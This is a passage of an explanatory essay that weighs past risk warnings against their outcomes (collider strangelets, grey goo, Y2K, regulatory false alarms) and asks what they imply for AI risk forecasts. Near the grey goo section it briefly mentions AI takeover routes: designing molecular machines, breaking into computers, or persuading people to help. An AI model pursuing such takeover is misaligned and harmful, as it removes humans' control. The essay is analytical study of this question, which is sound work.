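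Physicists have made serious mistakes when the stakes were high. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it produced 15 because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. There have also been errors in copying the collider bounds. Kent's published paper gave one of them at double its value, which Kent corrected in 2015, and AI Impacts translates 10⁻⁵ as "one in ten thousand" instead of one in 100,000.

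The RHIC safety case also turned out to have a flaw. When the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the cosmic-ray argument did not account for a bias, because only people whose planet has survived can look back at its record. Correcting for this did not reveal a greater danger, and their bound on the risk, 10⁻¹² a year, was tighter than the one from Dar and colleagues.

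The other unknown, P(X|not A), is much harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues suppose, for illustration, that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, which means that with 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of disaster would have to be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, P(X|not A) would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume a figure that low without a substantive argument.

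There is at least a partial argument for it. A flaw in a proof of safety is not evidence of danger, and someone who discards the Moon calculation still has the other reasons for thinking strangelets harmless. If the committee's four conditions were independent and each had a 10% chance of being true, the chance of all four would be 1 in 10,000, which is below 0.15%. The independence assumption is weak, because all four conditions depend on the same incomplete understanding of quark matter. Kent made a similar point about combining the theory with the observational bounds, since the bounds also rely on theory.

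Separate arguments help most when they can't fail for the same reason. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Ord and colleagues praised the LHC black hole analysis for layering its arguments in this way, though they still wanted more work before the machine ran.

Ord and colleagues argued that the formula would not forbid everything, even though no argument can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will end the world. They said that nobody knows of any way a pencil could do so, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster. Colliders were different because physicists had described specific ways they might cause one.

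### What safe running adds

RHIC first collided gold nuclei in 2000 and delivered its last colliding beams in February 2026 (Dunlop and Fischer 2026, *The many lives of RHIC*). CERN shut down the LHC for an upgrade at the end of June 2026 and plans to restart it in 2030 (Conover 2026, *CERN shutters the Large Hadron Collider for a major transformation*). Neither machine caused the feared disaster, and a ban can't explain its absence, because both machines ran. The collider warnings were false alarms, like the earlier fear of igniting the atmosphere.

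The collider scares are unusual cases, though. The specialists who examined the dangers mostly thought them remote or impossible, and had calculations to support that view before the machines started. It is far from clear that anyone could do the same for AI. The collider scares are therefore a reason to doubt public alarm over dangers that specialists have analysed and dismissed, but they are much weaker evidence about a danger that many specialists still take seriously after studying it.

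The years of safe running are a weak test of the bounds. If RHIC made the 2 × 10¹¹ collisions that physicists originally planned, its record limits the chance of disaster to about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per collision, with 95% confidence. The supernova bound was already more than 100 million times tighter. As with recombinant DNA, a safe outcome is little evidence against a forecast of 1% risk. It favours a forecast of 1 in 50 million over that one by odds of only 1.01 to 1. RHIC's record also doesn't exclude the slow disaster that Dar and colleagues considered, in which a strangelet could take billions of years to consume the Earth.

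RHIC's measurements were more informative than the absence of a catastrophe. Its detectors found no strangelets. Collisions between copper nuclei, which are close in size to iron, fitted the same furnace model as collisions between gold nuclei, which supported the committee's use of iron on the Moon as evidence. But physicists could make these checks only after switching the machine on, and one result surprised them. The committee had described the hot matter RHIC was designed to create as a gas of almost freely moving quarks and gluons, the particles that bind quarks together, but it turned out to be a nearly perfect liquid. The safety case still held because it did not depend on that description, but the theorists had been wrong about a basic property of the matter RHIC would create.

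## What became of the warnings about self-replicating nanotechnology?

The colliders ran for years, which tested at least part of what people feared from them, but the best-known warning about nanotechnology concerned a machine that nobody has built. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Eric Drexler described "assemblers", molecule-sized machines that would build things by moving reactive molecules into exact positions. An assembler that could make almost anything could also make another assembler. Drexler warned that if such machines could live in the open and feed on almost anything, they might out-compete real bacteria and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". People came to call this scenario grey goo.

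### The doubling arithmetic

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reprints Drexler's estimate of replication speed, which started from the number of atoms in the machine. The parts of a simple replicator came to less than 150 million atoms, and Drexler allowed a billion to leave a wide margin. Working at a million atoms a second, the machine would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, about as long as a bacterium takes to divide in good conditions.

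One machine working alone would make 36 copies in ten hours. But each copy would also start copying itself, so the number would double every 1,000 seconds:

number of machines after *t* seconds = 2^(*t*/1000)

At one doubling every 1,000 seconds, the machines would double 36 times in ten hours, and 2³⁶ is about 69 billion. If they consisted mostly of carbon, all 69 billion would weigh about a milligram, and probably nobody would notice them. Another 70 doublings, in less than 20 hours, would bring their mass to about 10¹⁵ kilograms, roughly the mass of carbon in all living things.

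Drexler's arithmetic is correct, but it assumes unlimited food and no other obstacles. By the same reasoning, the descendants of a single bacterium dividing every 20 minutes would outweigh all life on Earth within two days. Bacteria have had billions of years to do this and have always run out of food or met some other limit. That record is reassuring about replicators that resemble bacteria, but less so about the ones Drexler had in mind, which would be tougher and could eat almost anything.

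### Bill Joy's essay

*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) brought the scenario to a much wider public. Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published the essay in the magazine Wired. He quoted Drexler's warning and grouped nanotechnology with genetic engineering and robotics because the products of all three, unlike a bomb, might copy themselves. He thought individuals or small groups could misuse these technologies without rare materials or large facilities, and he proposed that society give up the most dangerous research.

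Conversations with physicists had convinced Joy that nanotechnology might not work, or at least not soon. In 1999 a physicist told Joy that molecular electronics, which uses single molecules as parts of circuits, had become practical. Joy's opinion changed completely, and Joy judged the breakthrough that would make assemblers possible "quite likely within the next 20 years". The news was weak evidence about assemblers, because a molecule that works as a switch is very far from a machine that can build a copy of itself.

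### How fast could replicators consume the biosphere?

Joy's essay helped prompt the first attempt to check the scenario with numbers. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), Robert Freitas, who worked at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, assumed an even faster machine than Drexler's, with 70 million atoms and a copying time of 100 seconds. If nothing slowed it down, it could convert the biosphere into copies of itself in a little over two hours. Freitas then considered what would limit its speed.

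Replicators that escaped from one laboratory by accident and drifted on the wind would need about a month to spread around the world. An attacker could cut that time to about six hours by releasing them at 10,000 evenly spaced sites. Shortages of chemical elements would also slow copying. The designs of the time used far more sulphur than living things contain, and waiting for enough of it could make copying up to 41 times slower.

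Waste heat was a more general limit. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of machines would release about 100 megajoules. The calculation for a slow, inconspicuous conversion goes roughly as follows:

1. The biosphere weighs about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, so the total heat is about 5 × 10²³ joules.
2. A warmer planet radiates more heat into space. If the Earth warmed by about 4°C, it could shed an extra 10¹⁶ watts or so.
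3. Dividing the heat by that rate gives 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 20 months.

Faster replicators would run hotter, so satellites would detect them sooner, and Freitas concluded that people would have time to respond. But his estimate of 20 months' warning assumes that the replicators run cool. By his own figures, the last doubling could take only about 12 days if the Earth heated to the boiling point of water. Early warning also helps only if people have a defence, and the main defences in the paper were other nanorobots, which nobody knew how to build either.

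Freitas considered a variant called "gray dust", airborne replicators that would run on sunlight and take their carbon from the air. They could blot out the sun in two days, not counting the time they would need to spread. Instruments of the time would have noticed the dimming only about three and a half hours before the blackout was complete, although better dust monitors might have caught it earlier. The proposed remedy was a planet-wide net of microscopic mesh, which defensive nanorobots would carry down through the atmosphere.

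Freitas thought that replicators able to eat the biosphere were "highly unlikely to arise solely by accident", because designing one would take long, deliberate effort. He nevertheless called for an immediate international moratorium on building machines that could forage and copy themselves, and for satellites to watch for unexplained hot spots.

### Could anyone build an assembler?

Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, thought self-replicating nanotechnology was impossible. Baum (2003) introduced an exchange of letters between Smalley and Drexler in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*.

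Smalley had argued that an assembler would need many tiny "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction, and that these fingers would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go of what they held. Drexler replied that no assembler design had such fingers. The machine would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms would stay in place because they were bonded to their neighbours. Enzymes and ribosomes in living cells already do precise chemistry without fingers.

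Smalley took up the comparison with enzymes, which work in water. If an assembler also needed water, it could not make steel, silicon crystals or most of the other materials of modern technology, and it would share many of the weaknesses of living things. If it worked without water, it would depend on a kind of chemistry that chemists had failed to find for centuries. Smalley asked Drexler to describe that chemistry.

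Drexler answered that machinery would do the job of the liquid. Molecules in a solution drift until they happen to meet, but the conveyors and positioning devices in a "nanofactory" would bring together only the molecules that should react, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley was unconvinced. He wrote that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, and that probably very few reactions would work reliably this way.

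Neither man won the argument outright. Smalley showed that Drexler had no working recipe, but not that none exists. Drexler had done calculations but had not built a machine. Both also had a stake in the answer, since Smalley feared that frightening stories would cost nanotechnology its public support and Drexler wanted a national effort to build nanofactories. Smalley's objection was still serious for grey goo in particular. A replicator that needed water would be much more like a bacterium, and a dry one would have to do chemistry that nobody had demonstrated, using whatever raw material it found.

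Other observers also disagreed. The New Atlantis (2004) wrote that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler's version of nanotechnology. The Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003) reported that many participants at a British workshop thought self-replicating nanorobots were probably physically impossible. Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004) said that the idea of grey goo was probably mistaken, but that radical forms of nanotechnology might still be possible.

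### Factories without free-living replicators

By then grey goo was a public issue in Britain. A member of the Royal Society's working group on nanotechnology recalled in Physics World that remarks by the Prince of Wales in 2003 had led to banner headlines about nanorobots consuming the planet. The group's report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (July 2004), called for immediate research into a much more ordinary concern, the effects of nanoparticles (tiny particles of manufactured material) on health and the environment.

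A month earlier, Drexler and Chris Phoenix had argued in a paper, "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", that large-scale molecular manufacturing didn't need self-replicating machines. Drexler's letters to Smalley had already described the alternative, a computer-controlled desktop nanofactory that could make other nanofactories, among other things. Production could therefore still grow exponentially, but a nanofactory couldn't survive in a forest because it would have no way to find or digest food. Drexler (2004) described such systems as simpler and more efficient than self-replicating ones in *You have been 'grey gooed'*.

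If that is right, manufacturers would have no reason to build the dangerous machine, so it would be unlikely to escape from a factory. The argument doesn't cover someone who builds a replicator as a weapon. The press release for the paper, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), still described runaway replicators as physically possible, though beyond the tools of the time.

In a later comment on a journal's website, Drexler called the grey goo scenarios "popular fantasies" that had grown out of a few quite different statements in his 1986 book. This understates the book, in which he warned of replicators that could destroy the biosphere within days and said that people could not risk certain kinds of accidents with them.

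### An untested warning with failed dates

As of December 2026, nobody has built an assembler or a nanofactory, let alone a replicator that can survive in the open. Much research is called nanotechnology, but Drexler told Open Philanthropy (2015) that the word now often refers to largely unrelated work on materials and very small devices. Three chemists shared the 2016 Nobel Prize for molecular machines, which include molecules that work as motors. None of these machines can build a copy of itself from raw materials.

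Joy's 20 years ended in 2020. Kurzweil (2003) predicted in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* that by the 2020s molecular assembly would provide tools to fight poverty and disease and clean up the environment. That hasn't happened either, and there is little sign that it will before the decade ends.

These failures concern only part of the warning. The probability of a grey goo disaster by some date is the probability that someone builds a suitable replicator by then, multiplied by the probability of disaster if they do. Suppose a forecaster in 2000 had put the first at 70% by 2020 and the second at 5%, which gives 3.5% overall. The forecaster was probably overconfident about the 70%, but nobody had built such a replicator by 2020, so there was no evidence to test the 5%.

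So the warning as a whole belongs among the untested ones. One part of it may reasonably count as a false alarm: the fear that ordinary manufacturing would release replicators by accident. Freitas thought such an accident highly unlikely, and Phoenix and Drexler gave a good reason why manufacturers would avoid the risk altogether. But these arguments rest on theory about machines that don't exist, whereas biologists could test altered bacteria by feeding them to mice.

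Grey goo is hard to call a prevented harm. Assemblers failed to appear mainly because nobody worked out how to make them, whereas the researchers who wanted to make mirror bacteria gave up their plans because of the danger. The scare may have had some indirect effect by making scientists and funders avoid Drexler's programme. Drexler complained that US progress had suffered, but he blamed the belief that assemblers were impossible. If Smalley was right about the chemistry, more funding would have made little difference.

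### The same people warned about AI

Some sceptics regard grey goo as the closest parallel to the fear of AI, partly because the same people promoted both fears. They argue that if these people were wrong about nanotechnology, there is little reason to trust them about AI. Drexler was working at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory when *Engines of Creation* came out, and in it he named "thinking machines" alongside replicating assemblers as basic threats to life on Earth. Joy warned in his essay that intelligent robots, possible by 2030, might replace humanity. Freitas thanked Eliezer Yudkowsky for comments on a draft, and Yudkowsky later became one of the best-known people warning that AI could kill everyone.

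This is a fair point about the forecasters. Anyone who believes in a danger mainly because Joy or Yudkowsky does should take their records into account. In Kahneman and Tversky's formula, a failed forecast is a reason to give that person a lower *r*, which keeps the estimate closer to the class average. The two warnings also aren't independent, because they share authors. If one group's habit of trusting exponential curves produced both, they are closer to one data point than two.

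But the record is short and mixed. In his essay, Joy put dates on his predictions about both technologies, and AI, unlike assemblers, has arrived and is improving. Drexler's later work on AI was more moderate than the sceptics' argument suggests. He argued that very capable systems need not be agents with goals of their own, and disputed much of the case for an AI takeover. Many of the people now concerned about AI, including the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, took no part in the grey goo debate.

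Knowing who made an argument also doesn't show whether it is sound. The grey goo argument had trouble with particular steps, such as whether dry chemistry could work and why anyone would build a machine that forages. The argument for AI risk has different steps, which people can check regardless of who first proposed them. The two arguments overlap in scenarios where an AI takes over by designing molecular machines. Smalley's objections apply directly to those scenarios, but not to ones where an AI gains control by breaking into computers or persuading people to help it.

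## Was the Y2K computer problem a false alarm?

Nobody built the replicators that Drexler feared, so his warning was never tested. The Y2K warning concerned a fault already present in computers around the world, which would take effect on a known date. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and January 2000 passed with little disruption. People still disagree about whether the repairs were the reason.

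### Two missing digits

Many computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year. To find the age in 1999 of someone born in 1950, such a program subtracted 50 from 99 and got 49. In 2000 it would subtract 50 from 00 and get −50. Loeb (2026) gives this example in *New Initials, Old Issues*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, and describes three possible results. Some systems would keep working because they did nothing important with the date, others would accept the wrong number and corrupt their records, and others would stop working. It was very hard to predict which would happen to a particular system.

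The habit of writing years with two digits dated from punched cards, which had room for only about 80 characters, and from a time when computer memory was expensive. Two US standards, from 1968 and 1971, allowed two-digit years when computers exchanged data. Loeb traces the first published warning to the computer scientist Robert Bemer, who wrote in 1971 that two-digit years required "extreme caution". In 1979 Bemer added that a program might "fail from ambiguity in the year 2000".

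The warning did not reach a wide audience in the industry until 1993, when the Canadian programmer Peter de Jager published an article in Computerworld. De Jager recalled in an oral history by Columbia Engineering that the magazine supplied the title, "Doomsday 2000".

### From nuisance to doomsday

The engineers who worked on the problem mostly thought disaster possible but unlikely. Anderson (1999), in *The Millennium Bug*, reported the probabilities that he had given to a seminar at Cambridge University in July 1998, which he considered fairly typical of engineers' opinion at the time:

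- 5% for serious disruption across Britain, such as power cuts lasting more than 48 hours or a failure of the banking system.
- 15% for smaller but still significant disruption, such as the loss of local utilities in some areas.
- 60% for indirect disruption from business failures overseas.
- 20% for no measurable damage to the economy.

Consultants and officials often sounded more alarmed. According to Archives of IT, the research company Forrester predicted that 300 of the world's largest corporations would have serious failings in critical systems. In February 1999, the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem called Y2K a "worldwide collective crisis" in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*.

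Popular predictions went much further. Time magazine's cover in January 1999 showed an apocalyptic landscape, and some religious and survivalist groups expected the end of civilisation. They thought that many embedded chips, the small processors inside equipment such as lifts, pumps and aircraft, could fail at midnight and cause further failures until power, water and food supplies collapsed. De Jager did not believe this, and spent New Year's Eve on a flight over the Atlantic to show that flying was safe.

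Some people were also sceptical in advance. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in newspaper columns that most organisations should "fix on failure", which meant waiting for things to break and then repairing them. The Canberra Times reported in *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour* that Australia's Treasury had thought the greatest immediate threat was a loss of business and consumer confidence.

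### What the repairs cost

Nobody kept reliable accounts of the spending. Most of the estimates below come from the Senate committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). The last comes from the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which the United Nations and the World Bank had set up to coordinate national efforts.

| Who made the estimate | United States | World |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | about $100 billion | |
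| Gartner Group, a consultancy | $150–225 billion | |
| International Data Corporation, a research company | $134 billion | $320 billion |
| A Newsweek journalist | | $500 billion |
| International Y2K Cooperation Center | | $200 billion, private sector only |

Some of this money bought new computers and software that organisations would have needed within a few years anyway, so the totals overstate the cost of avoiding the fault.

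### The countries that did little

The ideal test would have been to repair a random half of the world's computers and leave the rest alone. The closest available substitute is a natural experiment, which compares groups that happened to prepare to different degrees.

*The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2004) uses the experience of countries that prepared little to argue that most Y2K spending was wasted. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and the country repaired only critical systems. Eastern Europe almost entirely ignored the problem. A British business group advised travellers to avoid Italy, and the US and Australian governments partly carried out plans to withdraw embassy staff from countries they considered unready. None of these poorly prepared countries suffered serious disruption. According to The Conversation, sceptics also cite South Korea and Russia, which did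 little and escaped.

Small firms provide a similar comparison within countries. The US government had worried about the country's 23 million small businesses. Many of them were not ready, but few reported failures. Surveys before January 1, 2000 had found that over 70% of companies had already experienced Y2K glitches, nearly all of them unknown to the public. Quiggin inferred that most small firms had successfully fixed problems as they occurred.

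One objection is that the unprepared countries used fewer computers. Quiggin thought this was absurd in Italy's case, and argued that countries with older machines should have had more of the faulty code. Before 2000, Anderson had written that British companies and their counterparts in South Korea and the Czech Republic could not both be right. They had similar equipment, but British companies such as BT and Unilever were spending nine-figure sums while their counterparts did nothing.

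Anderson also had direct evidence of what would happen without repairs. Cambridge University had asked its more than 150 departments, colleges and institutes, which ran everything from hospital clinics to particle accelerators, to check their systems. None of the bugs they found would have seriously affected the university if it had ignored them until January 2000. But this was one organisation, and suppliers had already provided patches for its major equipment.

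The poorly prepared countries did have some failures. The Senate committee reported that court computers broke down in Naples and Venice, and that a court system in Bari erased its data for 1999. Apartments in South Korea lost heat and hot water, and a failed boiler pump left 8,900 people in the Russian far east without heating. The committee could not verify every incident or confirm that Y2K had caused each one.

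Many other failures probably went unreported. Official bodies in 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, reported no incidents, although reliable news services had described some in those countries. According to *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*, in Deseret News, the committee's chairman, Senator Bob Bennett, said that many people overseas were too embarrassed to discuss their problems. Unlike a faulty payroll, though, a national power failure would have been very hard to hide.

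### Borrowed repairs

Countries that prepared little still received some protection, which weakens the comparison between them and countries that prepared heavily. Martyn Thomas, who had led the international Y2K services of the consulting firm Deloitte, argues in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017) that late starters were rescued by everyone else's work. In his account, early customers pressed suppliers to correct their products and paid for the development of repair tools. Repairs cost one or two dollars per line of code in 1996, and experts expected the price to pass four dollars by 1998, but it fell to a few cents.

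The Senate committee found other factors that protected late starters. Multinational companies repaired their foreign operations and pushed their host countries to prepare. Some countries did more work in the last two months of 1999 than outsiders realised. Others set their computers' clocks back, which postponed the problem, or put extra staff on duty to run equipment by hand.

Italy had also done more than its reputation suggested. It spent about $2.5 billion in 1999, or $97 per telephone line (the number of lines is a rough substitute for the number of computers). The United States spent about $195 per line. Italy therefore shows that a country could spend half as much per line as the United States and avoid disaster, but not that it could have spent nothing. Bulgaria is a better test because it spent only $2 per line, compared with $318 in Sweden. The Senate committee's list has only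 one entry for Bulgaria, about internet servers that were unavailable shortly after midnight. But Bulgaria probably depended less on computers.

Quiggin had two replies to the argument that countries such as Italy avoided trouble by borrowing repairs made elsewhere. First, officials had said that every country had to check vast numbers of individual devices, and if that was true, American work could not have saved Italy. This is a good objection to the way officials described the task. Second, if borrowing did work, Australia should have waited and borrowed too. That is good advice for one country but not for all of them, because somebody had to find the faults and develop the tools first.

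### The quiet year before

Quiggin also used evidence from 1999 that did not rely on comparing countries. Many systems had to handle dates in 2000 well before the new year, for example because an organisation's 2000 financial year began in 1999. Gartner expected 35% of failures to occur during 1999 and 65%, about twice as many, from January 2000 onwards. Since nobody had reported a failure of a critical system in 1999, Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was zero such failures, even without further repairs.

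The lack of critical failures was a good reason to become calmer as 1999 went on, and Thomas became fairly confident for much the same reason, though he still stored dried food and filled his baths with water. But when no failures are observed, the expected number could still be as high as three at 95% confidence, which is compatible with five or six critical failures in 2000. Organisations had also repaired many systems before they met a date in 2000, so the quiet year was partly a result of the work that Quiggin thought unnecessary.

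### Faults in tests and in hospitals

Engineers could set a computer's clock forward and watch what happened. When a Swedish nuclear utility tried this in 1998, the reactor's computers could not recognise the date and shut the reactor down. In a similar test at a Chrysler factory, the security system would not let anyone in or out. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that about 10% used dates. About 4% of those, or roughly three controllers, had faults.

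Reports of test failures deserve more weight than Quiggin (2005) gave them in *Mini Y2K on the way*, which dismissed them as anecdotes. A test shows what an unrepaired machine would have done, which nobody could learn from watching repaired machines in January 2000. The tests are weaker evidence about how much harm would have followed, because a reactor that shuts down has failed safely and guards can usually open a door by hand. Thomas also chose striking examples, and Kraft's result suggests that most tests found nothing.

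Tests did undermine the worst predictions. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2–3% of embedded chips to fail, but the failure rate in tests late in 1999 was 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. Quiggin's explanation was that a device that critically depended on the date would have failed whenever it lost power and its clock reset, so designers had good reason to avoid building one. The International Y2K Cooperation Center added that a "failure" in power or telephone equipment often meant only that operators received incorrect information while the service kept running.

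Some of the failures that still occurred were serious. From January 2000, a program in nine British hospitals miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. Women at high risk were told they needed no further tests. The error was discovered only after a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition. Waiting to fix systems until they fail works when a machine visibly stops, but this program kept running and gave plausible answers.

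Repairs could also cause harm. A faulty Y2K fix left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours. Thomas also reports 15 shutdowns of nuclear reactors in Spain, Ukraine, Japan and the United States, but this figure is doubtful. The Senate committee's list includes nuclear plants in all four countries and describes minor faults and one large drop in output, but no shutdowns.

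### Who gets credit when nothing happens?

Both sides expected a quiet January in countries that had made repairs. Suppose that on one view, repairs cut a country's chance of serious disruption from 50% to 5%, while on the sceptical view the chance was 1% with or without repairs. A well-prepared country would then have had a 95% chance of a quiet January on the first view and 99% on the second, so the quiet January it had is almost no evidence for one view over the other.

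The unprepared countries are more informative. If five of them each had an independent 50% chance of disruption, the chance that all five would escape was about 3%. On the sceptical view, that chance was 95%, so their escape favours the sceptics by about 30 to 1. But if repairs made elsewhere cut each country's risk to 10%, the chance that all five would escape was 59%, and the ratio falls to 1.6 to 1. The strength of the sceptics' best evidence therefore depends on how much those repairs protected the unprepared countries, which nobody measured.

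Quiggin explained why organisations were likely to overspend on Y2K repairs. A manager who recommended waiting would be blamed, and perhaps sued, if anything broke, while one who spent too much could say that the money had prevented a disaster. Few people had a reason to check afterwards whether it had. Australia's national effort cost an estimated A$12 billion, and the official report on it was 17 pages long and made no attempt to compare costs and benefits.

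Most people who have judged the episode also had a stake in it. The Senate committee had spent nearly two years urging people to prepare before it concluded that the expense was necessary. Thomas had sold Y2K services, and Quiggin had publicly mocked the scare. But Thomas and Quiggin disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Thomas accepts that suppliers, consultants and others exaggerated the threat to some extent. In *Y2K*, a retrospective 25 years later, Quiggin exempted systems that depended on exact timing from his advice to fix systems only when they failed, and he agreed in the comments that repairing critical systems in large organisations had been worthwhile.

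### A graded verdict

The engineers were right that two-digit dates would cause errors in much business and government software. Repairs prevented many of those errors, some of which would have been costly or dangerous, so this part of the warning counts as a prevented harm. Errors in most small systems would have been a nuisance, and checking all those systems in advance was probably a poor use of money. The fear that embedded chips would fail in large numbers and cause societies to collapse was a false alarm. The evidence against it comes from tests of the chips themselves, so it does not depend on how anyone interprets the lack of serious failures in January 2000.

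AI sceptics who count Y2K as a simple false alarm are judging the doomsday predictions and ignoring the engineers' more modest ones. Anderson had given a 20% chance to an outcome close to what happened in Britain. Someone who had been certain of that outcome did better, but gave it only five times the probability Anderson did. His forecast also allowed for repairs that were already under way, so the result is weak evidence about the danger of doing nothing.

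### What Y2K might teach about AI

*Y2K*, a post written for people working on AI safety, treats the episode as a success that they should hope to repeat. A reader's comment on the post points out how much it helped that anyone could change a computer's date and see what would happen if nothing was fixed. AI has no equivalent test for its most serious dangers, no fixed deadline and no known repair.

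Loeb argues instead that attention to doomsday scenarios, about both Y2K and AI, distracts people from their growing dependence on systems they do not see. The two-digit year was a dull technical standard that saved money, and it became dangerous because computers came to run power, banking and telephones. Organisations are now building AI into the same services, also to save money, so even people who refuse to use AI may come to depend on it. Loeb wants people to look more closely at the standards engineers are adopting today and the trouble those standards might cause in thirty years.

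Y2K is a useful comparison for estimating the risk that AI will disrupt essential services. It has little bearing on extinction or takeover, and Loeb concedes that we cannot learn from Y2K whether AI will end the world. For essential services, the precedent is partly reassuring because systems proved less tightly connected in 2000 than many people had feared. They may have become more tightly connected since then, and Thomas argued in 2017 that the risk of catastrophic failure was much higher than it had been in 1999.

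## How often have such warnings been wrong, and what follows for the next one?

The warnings about gene-splicing, colliders, nanotechnology and Y2K are famous partly because no disaster followed, so they can't show how often warnings in general are wrong. Estimating that requires a larger set of cases, chosen by some rule other than fame. The most thorough attempt covers health and environmental warnings, but its starting point was a set of cases that other people had already called false alarms.

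### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Critics of precautionary regulation often complain that it makes governments act against dangers that don't exist. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of a European Environment Agency report, Hansen and Tickner checked how often this had happened. They searched the literature for phrases such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. This gave them 88 cases that somebody had described as needless regulation. They then compared each case with current scientific opinion, preferring the conclusions of international bodies such as the World Health Organization to those of national agencies, and relying on journal papers only when neither had reviewed the question.

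They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had suspected a risk and taken measures to reduce it, and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk. The phrase means a confidence of 67% to 95% on a scale that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change used. Only four of the 88 cases qualified.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
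| Real risk | 28 | Destruction of the ozone layer |
| Unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 | The measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only one of several risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 | Nitrites, which can form carcinogens but prevent botulism in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

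The United States required warning labels on saccharin in 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats, but later research indicated that the mechanism does not operate in people. Regulators were also slow to allow food irradiation, which a WHO review found safe in 1981. The other two false alarms weren't about new technologies. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture decided to have extra corn planted because it expected a crop disease to ruin much of the harvest. The disease returned but did far less damage than the year before.

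The fourth was swine flu. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a strain resembling the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and one of them died. Much of the case for alarm came from past epidemics. Big ones had struck in 1946, 1957 and 1968, eleven years apart, so another seemed due before the end of the decade. One theory held that dangerous strains came back after 60 or 70 years. No new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. The government set out to vaccinate the whole population and reached 40 million people, but the epidemic never came, and the vaccination programme harmed or killed some of those vaccinated. All three arguments took the outside view, but they relied on very few epidemics.

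### What four out of 88 means

The review found four false alarms among 88 cases, or 4.5%, but we can't take that as the share of all warnings that are false. The 88 cases were all suspected false alarms, so false alarms should have been unusually common among them. On the other hand, the review defined false alarms narrowly. For example, the claim that a vaccine caused autism frightened many British parents into refusing it, and large studies found no link. The review doesn't count this as a false alarm because health agencies never restricted the vaccine.

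The same rule would leave out the warnings about colliders and grey goo, because no regulator acted on them. Neither they nor Y2K appear among the 88 cases. A few cases, such as ozone and global warming, concern harm to the whole planet, but most concern a particular chemical, food or medical product. The review therefore measures how often regulators overreact rather than how often predictions of doom are wrong.

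Even for ordinary hazards, the false-alarm rate depends heavily on how the unregulated and unsettled cases are counted. If only the 28 real risks and the four false alarms count, 12.5% were false. Adding the 11 unregulated cases as false alarms raises this to 15 out of 43, or 35%. That is too high, because one of the 11, a contraceptive device called the Dalkon Shield, did injure many users. Counting every unsettled case as false too gives 47 out of 75, or 63%.

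Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argued that the reviewers had accepted weak evidence of harm when deciding which risks were real. Cox was responding to the first version of the review, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). According to Cox, the reviewers treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values, for example, and statistical associations as known causes. By these criteria they could have counted a nonexistent hazard as real, which might explain why they found so few false alarms.

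Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but remain confident that genuine false alarms are rare. They suggest that real hazards might appear on lists of false alarms because some companies recruited scientists and politicians to deny the risks of their products. Cox's criticism weakens the finding that a third of the cases were real more than it weakens the finding that few were demonstrably false. But the second finding is modest, because it is hard to demonstrate that a hazard is absent.

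### Whoever compiles the list largely sets the rate

Hansen and Tickner took most of their 88 cases from a handful of books and reports. For 28 of the cases, they cite Lieberman and Kwon's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, from the American Council on Science and Health. Lieberman and Kwon included only scares they considered unfounded, so their selection made the rate of false alarms 100%. Hansen and Tickner accepted two of the 28 as false alarms and judged six to be real risks.

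James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argued in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* that AI is only the newest of many scares and that all the earlier ones were mistaken. His examples include predictions of famine in the 1960s, overpopulation and peak oil. He accepts that nuclear war posed an existential threat, but treats it as the one exception and does not count the warnings about it as failures. He does count a 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions of people, because Covid-19 killed 7 million, although a forecaster who had dismissed the warning altogether would have done worse.

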